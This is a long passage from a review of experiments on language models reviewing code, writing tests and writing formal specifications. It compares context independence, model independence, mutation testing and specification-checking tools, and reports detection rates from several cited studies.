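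Planted errors can differ a great deal from those a model makes itself, so the best evidence for model review comes from an experiment that used models' own errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and submitted either the draft or a corrected version. The researchers used hidden tests to determine which programs were correct.

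| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs, and GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of them itself. If a review were only another random attempt at the problem, it would break about as many programs as it fixed. GPT-5.5 broke only 6 when reviewing its own work, a difference that is unlikely to be luck, so a model can correct some of its own errors without outside feedback. One of the fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

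But these reviewers had the problem statement, which is an external reference, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do without one. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from checking. Claude got 106 programs right by itself and only 104 when it started from GPT-5.5's drafts, so it may have been solving the problems again. Writing with GPT-5.5 and reviewing with Claude also cost about twice as much per problem as using Claude alone.

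When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's programs, it broke 13 and fixed 3. In one case it replaced a working method for calculating a moving median with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the prompt encouraged such rewrites because it had no step for deciding whether the draft needed changes before GPT-5.5 wrote a final program.

Claude's own errors were much harder to fix. Its drafts failed on only ten problems, and each reviewer left seven of those unsolved. Claude's review left 21% of GPT-5.5's failures uncorrected, and GPT-5.5's review of its own work left 36%. Ten failures are too few for a reliable rate, but a strong writer's remaining errors may well fall mostly on problems that reviewers also find hard. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's similar finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

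A reviewer that could run tests would have reason to leave most of the working drafts alone, but it might still have trouble repairing the others. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Olausson and colleagues in which models gained only modestly from repairing their own code because they were poor at explaining what was wrong. The gains were larger when a stronger model did the repair, and people's debugging advice was much more useful than the models' own.

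### When judging is easier than producing

Defenders of AI review can answer the circularity claim by arguing that a checker need not be able to do the work it checks. Solving a Sudoku puzzle can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. Similarly, a reviewer can show that a program is faulty by giving one input it handles wrongly, although showing that it handles every input correctly is much harder.

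Lu and colleagues tested when this advantage is real, using 37 models and nine sets of questions. They assumed that a producer keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, and they measured

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a producer is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of wrong answers, then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points. A checker that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would produce no gain.

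The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Checkers accepted more of a producer's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. These results are better evidence for model independence than Song's experiment because they cover many pairs of models, though none of the models had more than 72 billion parameters.

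Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on recalling facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. There is a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, although Lu and colleagues put it among the tasks without one. In a test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, the checker multiplies the matrices by a random list of zeros and ones instead of by each other. This takes far fewer steps than repeating the multiplication, and each try exposes a wrong product at least half the time. A model that repeats the whole calculation doesn't benefit from the shortcut, so the checking method can matter as much as the task.

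A second reading can also catch ordinary slips, even when the reader is no more capable than the writer. Claude's perfect score on the textbook bugs and GPT-5.5's repairs to its own programs support this.

But checking is easy only when the reviewer knows the rule. Every model in these experiments had the rules of Sudoku or could recall them. To catch the diagnosis-coding bug, the reviewers had to recall a line from a medical coding manual, and all four failed. Checking against a company's own contract is harder still if the contract has never been public, because a model can't learn its terms from public text.

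## Experiments on tests written by models

A model that cannot judge a program by reading it can still write a test and run it. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but the model has to supply both the input and the expected output. If it takes the expected output from the code, the test can only confirm that the code does what it does. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), a paper on generating tests, calls this a "circularity of error". The tests are independent of the code only if the expected outputs come from another source, such as the task description.

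### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how well five models find faults in their own programs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three public sets of Python exercises, and the researchers kept only programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, since those faults are easy to find. For each task, they then kept only the program that failed the fewest tests. The remaining faults were therefore harder to find than the models' faults in general.

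The model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A fault counted as found if some test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program. Tests written in the new conversation found about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty program. The gap ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points and was statistically significant for all five models.

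In new conversations, adding the code to the task description lowered the detection rate by 13 points on average. Models given both did only about 2 points better than models given the code alone, so they seem to have relied on the code and largely ignored the description. Asking them to summarise the code, reason step by step or check their own tests did not raise the rate to the level reached with the description alone.

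The number of tests does not explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests when it checked its own tests and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty and reference programs behave differently, regardless of the output the test expected. Tests written from the description were often the least likely to use such an input, though they found the most faults. Models that were given the code apparently wrote tests that reached the fault but recorded the faulty output as correct, like the billing test that runs 1,500 units and expects $120.

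Even without seeing the code, the models missed three quarters of these faults. The detection rate also doesn't account for tests that reject correct programs, so a suite could score well and still raise many false alarms.

### Tests that assert the bug

Faulty code written by people can also mislead a model that writes tests for it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write tests for 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that people made in open-source Java projects, each with its fix. They ran every test on both the buggy and the fixed version. They call a test *misguided* if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, because such a test asserts the bug as correct behaviour.

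For example, one method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same characters, even when the program stores them as different types of object. The buggy version returns "false" when the types differ. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring "false".

| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy method | 3.84% | 2.98% |
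| The fixed method | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| The buggy method and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |

All the percentages are small because most tests never exercise the bug. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed one. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues counted all of these tests as misguided, which greatly exaggerated the effect.

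The model wrote the description itself from the buggy method, and was told to state what the method was meant to do. Some descriptions must have carried the bug over, since models given the description instead of the method's code still wrote misguided tests. But replacing the code with its description raised the average number of methods in which a model exposed the bug from 45 to 73. Adding the description without removing the code raised it only to 52. With neither the method's code nor its description, models exposed the bug in 55 methods, so by this count seeing the buggy code was worse than not seeing it. The models still had the method's name and the surrounding code, and they may have remembered these well-known projects from training, so the results could be less favourable for new software.

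Models that wrote more bug-exposing tests when given fixed code also wrote more misguided tests when given buggy code. The correlation was 0.90 for the numbers of tests and 0.72 for their proportions. A model that is good at working out what code does will also reproduce the code's mistakes more faithfully.

### A checker that starts from the specification

Sion and April, who described the four gaps between what people need and what the tests check, also ran an experiment on who should write the tests. They registered their two main hypotheses in advance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications, five times each, and wrote its own tests. One service handled documents and payments, one room bookings and one equipment loans. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, leaving no natural faults to find, so the researchers measured how many of 46 seeded faults each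 test suite detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Claude in a new context, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| Claude in a new context, from the specification and the code | 93.7% |
| Claude in a new context, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% |

The first registered comparison was between the builder and the checker that read the specification before the code. Of the 46 faults, the checker detected 11 faults more often than the builder, the builder detected one fault more often, and they detected the other 34 equally often (p = 0.006). The faults they detected at different rates mostly involved interactions that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, a key that prevents duplicate payments should belong to a user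 and keep working after the user logs in again. Two faults tied something like this to a single login session. The builder's tests never detected them, while the checker's tests detected them in 6 of 10 opportunities.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of a fresh context, because the checker also had help that the builder did not. After reading the code, the checker received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to detect, and it could add tests to catch them. The checker that saw only the specification gives a cleaner comparison, and its lead over the builder was about half as large.

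Reading the code helped here but hurt in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, probably because the code here was correct. Zhao and colleagues' models also did best when they were shown correct code. A team that needs tests doesn't yet know whether its code is correct. If it writes the first tests from the specification and freezes them, as Sion and April's checker did, a fault in the code cannot influence those tests.

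The second registered comparison replaced Claude with GPT-5.5 as the checker. Claude did better on thirteen faults and GPT-5.5 on none, and GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder's own tests. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, so the result is not evidence that using a different developer's model is a disadvantage in itself.

Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the checkers' tests were false oracles, compared with 0.6% of the builder's. Most of these false oracles required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the program could not encode. The measured rate was originally 7% to 11%, because the researchers' software ran some tests incorrectly and recorded them as failures. Even a low rate matters when a single failure blocks a release. If each test in a suite of 100 has a 0.7% chance of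 being a false oracle, about half of such suites will contain at least one. After the researchers fixed their software, the most thorough Claude checker still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

### Are models blind to their own errors?

If shared misreadings are the main problem, a model's tests should catch fewer of its own errors than of other models' errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has data on this from an experiment in which models repaired programs after a software upgrade. An upgrade can change a result without causing an error message. For example, a program might print "3" where it used to print "Priority.HIGH". The researchers built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite.

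In the main experiments, a model repaired a program by choosing from a list of code fragments, so the researchers could also run every possible repair. They released a repair if it met the stated requirements on a set of visible inputs, and used hidden inputs to determine whether it was right. The table shows the share of all possible wrong repairs that they would release with each choice of visible inputs.

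| Visible inputs | Wrong repairs released |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs and one that the researchers wrote from the release note | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs and up to three that GPT-5.6-luna wrote from the release note | 7.0% |
| The same, without the inputs that GPT-5.6-luna marked as exempt | 15.7% |

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, wrote its inputs without seeing the program or the possible repairs. It also had to mark any input for which the old program's output was no longer required. Removing the marked inputs more than doubled the share of wrong repairs released, because those inputs tended to be the ones that revealed the change. The model was good at finding informative inputs but poor at judging which of the old outputs were still required.

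The percentages depend on how the researchers compiled the list of fragments. With a longer list, typical inputs let through 27.8% of wrong repairs, and adding the researchers' extra input reduced this to 4.5%. Chen and colleagues then added wrong repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs. Of 297 such repairs, 31 passed the researchers' input, 24 passed the model's inputs and 10 passed both. If the misses were independent, only two or three repairs would have passed both. Even so, using both sources let through about a third as many wrong repairs as using the researchers' input alone.

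Four models then wrote test inputs for their own use and made repairs themselves. These inputs reduced the number of wrong repairs released for every model, but no reduction was statistically significant. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 71 to 47 in 456 attempts with its own inputs, and to 8 with the researchers' input.

The models looked especially weak at writing inputs that caught their own mistakes. Qwen3-8B's inputs missed 33% of its wrong repairs, while GPT-5.6-luna's missed 17% of the same repairs. But Qwen3-8B had produced valid inputs for only 30 of the 73 tasks, so Chen and colleagues compared the models on the 21 tasks for which all four had written at least one valid input. Each cell below gives the share of wrong repairs that the inputs missed.

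| Inputs written by | Repairs by GPT-5.6-luna | Repairs by Qwen3-8B | Repairs by gpt-oss-20b | Repairs by qwen3.6-35b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40.0% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 23.4% |

On average, models missed 16.1% of their own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models', so they were no worse at catching their own errors. But for gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b, the model's own inputs caught the fewest of its wrong repairs among the four models' inputs, while for the other two they caught the most. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and each cell in the table contains few wrong repairs. The table is better evidence that the ability of the model writing the inputs matters, since GPT-5.6-luna's inputs were the best or close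 to it against every model's repairs.

Another limit is that the models wrote only the inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, which is an external reference. A model that misread the release note could choose a useless input, but it could not record a wrong answer as correct, a mistake that models seem to have made in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues.

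### When the model also writes the answers

In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, models supplied the answers too. Three models each wrote a whole new program and one to five tests in a single reply, so the tests had no context independence. The table covers the programs that ran without errors on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs that passed the typical input and their own tests | Correct programs that passed their own tests |
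|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 15 of 23 | 153 of 176 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 10 of 65 | 56 of 109 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 of 43 | 33 of 94 |

GPT-5.6-luna's programs usually passed its own tests, whether the programs were right or wrong. The two weaker models' tests rejected most of the wrong programs, but they also rejected 49% and 65% of the correct ones, because the tests' expected outputs were often wrong. The researchers' input from the release note caught 8 of the 9 wrong programs that had passed gpt-oss-20b's tests, but only 4 of the 15 that had passed GPT-5.6-luna's. The samples are small, but they suggest that a strong model's remaining errors are hard to catch with either its own tests or a single well-chosen outside input.

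Writing tests from the specification alone avoids copying the code's mistakes, but the tests can still be wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write tests this way for one change in each of 140 open-source Python projects, with eight suites per change. They ran the suites on the developers' correct implementation, which passed only 30% of GPT-5.6's suites, 36% of Kimi K3's, 42% of GLM-5.2's and 56% of Claude Fable 5's. Depending on the model, 11% to 24% of the suites would not run at all, which can explain only part of these failures.

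Sion and April's false-oracle rate of at most 2.3% is much lower than this, partly because it is for single tests, not whole suites. If a suite has 30 tests and each has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, the suite will reject a correct program about half the time. Existing projects also have conventions and interfaces that a specification may not fully describe, so a test writer has more to guess.

The test suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations, depending on the model. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. Claude Fable 5's suites were the most likely to accept correct code, but they rejected the fewest wrong implementations.

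Cuadron and Gupta also had ten models review pairs of implementations, one right and one wrong, without knowing which was which. The reviewers could read the code and nearly always wrote and ran tests. These tests failed on the wrong implementation and passed on the right one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. The wrong implementations came from agents' real attempts, so they are probably a harder and more realistic sample than seeded faults.

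### Tests that match the errors models make

A test suite with correct expected outputs can still miss errors if its inputs don't trigger them. LiveCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its expected outputs from correct solutions but uses a model to help generate the inputs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a contest site with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

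Ma and colleagues also found that suites built mainly from model-generated data missed a far larger share of the bugs in human-written programs than in model-written ones. People's errors were much more varied than the models' errors, which were similar to each other. The LeetCode result suggests that teams checking only model-written code may also miss bugs, since some of the models' errors had gone uncounted because the benchmark's tests could not detect them.

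The suites were worse when models also wrote the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues asked models for 50 tests on each of 1,840 contest problems and found that many of the expected outputs were wrong. The suites often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect programs people had submitted, and caught all known incorrect programs on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own programs passed these tests easily but did much worse on official contest tests.

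Adding more tests of the same kind has a limited effect, as Kohli found with judges. If the tests' chances of exposing a bug have an average correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of tests is worth only about 1/ρ independent ones. If each test exposes the bug with probability p, the detection rate can therefore rise no higher than about

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

Suppose each test has a 20% chance of detecting a bug (p) and the correlation between tests (ρ) is 0.1. By Kohli's formula for effective votes, fifty tests are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones and detect the bug 85% of the time, while an unlimited number would detect it 89% of the time. In experiments with randomly generated inputs, the detection rate levelled off similarly as tests were added.

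Ma and colleagues had more success when they gave the model correct and incorrect human programs to analyse before it wrote test inputs. The expected outputs came from a correct solution. These suites caught 90.6% of incorrect programs, but they caught every known incorrect program on only 32.6% of the problems.

### A fresh context or a different model?

The experiments are easier to compare by what the researchers varied and where the expected outputs came from.

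| Comparison | Test writer's context | Test writer's model | Source of expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinou and colleagues | Varied | Same | Model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Varied | Same | Model |
| Sion and April, builder and Claude checker | Varied, with extra steps | Same | Model |
| Sion and April, Claude and GPT-5.5 checkers | Same | Varied | Model |
| Chen and colleagues, own and other models' repairs | Same | Varied | Old program |

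The case for context independence is stronger. Konstantinou and colleagues held the model fixed and found a large difference with each of the five models. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) adds a little support from a pilot study of ten bugs. Given only a requirement, four of the five models tested wrote oracles that agreed slightly more often with the requirement than with the program.

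Using a different model does not remove the need for a fresh context, because faulty code biases a model toward wrong tests whoever wrote the code or the tests. People wrote the buggy code in Defects4J, so none of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested was checking its own work, but they still wrote tests that asserted the bugs. Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability that three models assigned to tests written by other developers' models. On average, all three assigned misguided tests a higher probability when the prompt contained the buggy code than when it contained the fix.

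The evidence is too weak to settle whether model independence helps. Neither comparison in the table found a benefit, but Sion and April compared two models of possibly different ability, and Chen and colleagues took the answers from an external reference. Cuadron and Gupta's reviews are a more direct sign that a model shares the assumptions in its own code. Their three GPT reviewers each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct implementations but only 14% to 34% of their own. The reviewers were therefore more likely to reject another model's code whether or not it was correct, which doesn't show that they were better at finding errors.

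A better experiment would start with programs that are wrong because a model misread the specification. The same model and an equally capable one from another developer would then each write tests, including the expected outputs, from the specification alone. Since models from different developers often make different mistakes on other tasks, the second model would probably catch some misreadings that the first repeats. Until someone measures this, the better-supported precaution is to have the same model write the tests in a new conversation that doesn't include the code.

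### Measuring and widening a test suite

A team usually has no list of known bugs to judge its tests against. One substitute is *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing ">" with "≥" or 8 with 9, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one of them fails on it. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants detected, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original program.

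Mutation scores are more informative than line coverage, which shows only that the tests ran a line, not that they would detect a mistake in it. But test suites with high mutation scores can still miss many faults. In Sion and April's study, the builder's suites had a median mutation score of 95.2% but missed 15% of the seeded faults. GPT-5.5's suites scored 96.6% and missed as many.

The mutation score also cannot reveal a false oracle. The producer's test for the faulty billing function wrongly expects $120 for 1,500 units. If a mutant charges 9 cents instead of 8, the bill is $135, the test fails, and the score counts the mutant as detected. If a mutation happened to correct the function, the bill would be $140 and the test would fail again. The score would count this rejection of a correct program as another detected mutant.

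A team can also use mutation testing to extend a test suite, by giving a model the undetected mutants and asking for tests that detect them. This works well when the program is correct, but if the program is faulty, the model may write a test that detects the mutant by expecting the faulty output. Mutants of existing code are unlikely to expose a missing feature, such as a discount that the developer forgot. Chen and colleagues cite a study of ten Java libraries in which Paul and Holmes found that tests never checked a substantial share of the documented behaviour. Most of the unchecked behaviour was in methods with high line coverage, and often with high mutation scores too.

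*Property-based testing* widens the range of inputs instead. Someone states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks it. For the billing function, the rule might be that each extra unit adds either 8 or 10 cents. The faulty function breaks this rule only between 1,000 and 1,001 units. If the tool picks starting points at random from the first 10,000 whole numbers, a thousand attempts have only about a 10% chance of finding the fault.

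A rule closer to the contract would work much better. Above 1,000 units, the correct bill is 8 cents per unit plus $20, and the faulty function breaks this rule on every input in that range. But a model that has misread the contract would leave the $20 out of the rule, and the function would then pass however many inputs the tool tried.

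## Experiments on whether specifications say what was meant

If a formula is based on the same misreading as the faulty billing function, proving that the function satisfies it is as circular as the producer's own test, though it looks far more rigorous. A specification can also be too weak, which is harder to notice because everything in it is true.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a routine that sorts a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order:

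out[i] ≤ out[j], whenever i < j.

A correct sorting routine satisfies this, and a verifier can prove it. But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it too, because an empty list has no items out of order. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, the same number of times:

count(v, out) = count(v, in), for every value v.

If the condition required only that the same values appear in both lists, and not that each value appear the same number of times, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Together, the two conditions permit exactly one output for every list of numbers.

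### Specifications written from code that may be wrong

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often a wrong program passes because of a bad specification. They gave three models a programming-contest problem and a human-written C program for it, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification is faithful to the problem, the proof should fail for a wrong program. The table shows the results for the 903 wrong programs.

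| Specification | Proof | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the problem | Fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful in some other way | Fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Copies the program's error | Succeeds | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the error | Succeeds | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | Either | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | None | 413 | 176 | 390 |

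Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification. Wrong programs passed 185 times, more often because the specification had copied the error than because it was too weak. Wang and colleagues labeled the specifications by running them on test cases, and these labels agreed only moderately with their own reading of a sample. The count of 185 doesn't depend on the labels.

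The verifier accepted 7% of the attempts on wrong programs (the 185 passes) and only 18% of the attempts on 500 correct programs. If half of a team's programs were correct, about 27% of those that passed would be wrong. That share would be 13% with GPT-5.5's specifications and 39% with GPT-5.4-mini's.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues had the models reason in English about programs for 200 of the problems, with no formal specification. GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones, so if half the programs were correct, about 7% of those it accepted would be wrong. In this experiment, a proof that a program met a model's specification was weaker evidence of correctness than the same model's judgment after reasoning in English.

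A team that chooses whichever specification leads to a successful proof could end up with a worse specification. One problem defines diamonds of cells step by step. The first diamond is a single cell, and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. A correct program calculated the number of cells in the nth diamond directly as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also saw the problem, it wrote out the step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that the definition and the formula were equal. The second specification was closer to the requirement, but a tool that kept only proved specifications would discard it. Across all the correct programs, proofs succeeded for 23% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone and 18% of those they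 wrote from the code and the problem.

Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the required conditions before seeing the code, then revise the specification using feedback from the verifier and a model judge. This raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification from 25% to only 29%.

### Translating the specification back into English

A more direct approach is to compare the specification with the requirement. But a model that knows the goal is to sort a list may assume that the specification covers everything sorting requires and overlook what is missing. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, therefore divides the work between two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. The second checks whether this translation and the requirement guarantee the same thing.

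For example, one requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removed the last element instead. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the second model reported that the wrong element had been removed.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. The formal statements were either contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or mathematical theorems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The researchers made faulty pairs by altering one side. They also rewrote many correct statements without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a double negation, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing edits. The scores are balanced accuracy in percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

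| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with the formal text also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Showing the judge the formal text lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points because the judge rejected more of the faithful statements. The published figures imply that the judge also caught slightly more of the faulty ones in the three proof languages. Most of claimcheck's advantage over the second method likewise came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while a single model with the list caught 95.9%. A team that mainly wants to avoid approving faulty statements might prefer the method with the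 lower overall score.

Another variation gives better evidence about shared context. When Amster and colleagues showed the translating model the requirement, the share of faulty statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The model apparently read the requirement into the specification.

The method may matter less as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91 to 95 when it compared the two texts in one step, and dividing the work added almost nothing once it had the list. The researchers tried this only with the formal text visible to the judge. The faults were also easier to detect than real ones. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the faulty statements were the opposite of the correct one. In an earlier test that Amster and colleagues cite, which used Lean statements written by models, translating back did worse than comparing directly.

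### Agreement among code, comments and annotations

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) checks three descriptions of a program against each other: the code, an English docstring, and formal annotations, which are conditions on the inputs and outputs. A program must pass all six checks.

| Check | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Dafny's verifier proves that the code meets them |
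| Annotations to code | GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations, and its outputs match on five inputs |
| Docstring to code | GPT-4 writes new code from the docstring, and its outputs match on five inputs |
| Docstring to annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny proves them equivalent |
| Annotations to docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and judges that it means the same |
| Code to docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and judges that it means the same |

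Clover accepted the correct versions of 45 of 60 textbook programs when it tried each check once, and 52 when it allowed ten tries. It rejected all 240 faulty versions either way. Each faulty version changed one or two of the three descriptions, but the code still satisfied the annotations, so the verifier alone would have accepted it.

The checks became less effective as more of the descriptions agreed. When the researchers weakened only the annotations, the docstring-to-annotations check caught all 60 faults, even with ten tries. When they also weakened the docstring in the same way, no single check caught more than 43. GPT-4 often failed to detect that one docstring omitted something the other included. It may also have filled gaps with familiar code. A model asked to write code whose output is in order will probably write a normal sorting routine, which makes the weak annotation appear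 complete.

Sun and colleagues did not test versions in which all three descriptions agree on the wrong behaviour. In the billing example, the docstring could state that customers above 1,000 units pay 8 cents for every unit, the code could charge that amount, and the annotation could require bill(n) = 8n. All six checks should then pass, because none of them uses the contract. Clover can catch the misreading only if the docstring comes from someone who understood the contract.

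A stricter comparison of code and specification has the same limit. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) also requires a proof that the specification permits only the result the code gives. This would expose the weak sorting specification, which permits an empty list. But a specification copied from faulty code matches that code exactly and would pass. Zeng and colleagues therefore also have a model translate the specification into English for the user to confirm.

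### Errors in specifications that experts wrote

When people write the specifications, they avoid the model's misreadings but can introduce their own. Sun and colleagues ran Clover on a public set of 50 Dafny programs that people had translated and annotated by hand. Clover could handle 33 of them and rejected nine, six of which were wrong. In five of those six, the docstring contradicted the conditions on the input, and in the other, the conditions on the output were too weak to express the task. Zeng and colleagues put the error rate from this analysis at 10%. They then reviewed the collection themselves and found errors or ambiguities in another 18% of the specifications.

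In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems, each with a Lean specification that a person had written as the standard. AI agents wrote their own specification for each problem and tried to prove it equivalent to the standard one. When they failed, they had to explain why. The audit identified 80 of the 161 standard specifications as arguably wrong, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding.

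Another 13 problem descriptions had a second defensible reading. Where the standard specification was sound, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 77 of 80 problems in its first two runs but proved only 61 equivalent to the standard. Disagreement with an expert's specification is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't establish which specification is right.

Models may already write better specifications than some experts do, at least for short problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compared generated specifications with the human-written ones for 188 Lean problems. The researchers judged 2.6% of the generated specifications to be wrong, a lower rate than for the human-written ones. A model judge had approved seven wrong specifications, and testing on many generated inputs exposed two of them.

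Attempting a proof can also reveal errors in a specification. *Vero* (2026), another benchmark, let agents submit a machine-checked proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that several specifications conflict. Such errors can survive expert review. But this method finds only specifications that demand too much. A specification that demands too little is easy to satisfy, and a successful proof gives nobody a reason to recheck it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) examined a sample of specifications for which models had produced proved programs, and found roughly 9% too weak and another 15% poorly translated.

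### Behaviour scenarios drafted by models

Many teams write specifications in Gherkin, a format that a customer can read without training in logic. Each scenario has a "given", a "when" and a "then", like the earlier example in which a customer with 1,500 units receives a bill for $140. Zietsman cites two studies as early evidence that models have made such scenarios much less work to write.

In *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (Fonseca, Lima and Faria, 2025), a tool used a language model to draft 60 test scenarios for 13 real tasks on BMW's mobile app. The researchers rated 93.3% of the scenarios valid, but checked only the syntax, such as whether the required keywords were present. All nine practitioners surveyed agreed that the scenarios captured the acceptance criteria. The team used the scenarios as documentation and did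 not run them as tests, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch a bug. The tool gave the model summaries of the new code along with the task description, so a scenario could have repeated a developer's misreading of the task.

Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, had Claude and Llama turn 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into Gherkin. Ten university students with training in the format rated the 60 results, with two students rating each one. Raters chose one of the top two categories for completeness in 94% of the 120 assessments. But the second category allows minor omissions, and raters found something missing in a quarter of the assessments. Of the 105 written comments, 64 pointed out a possible problem.

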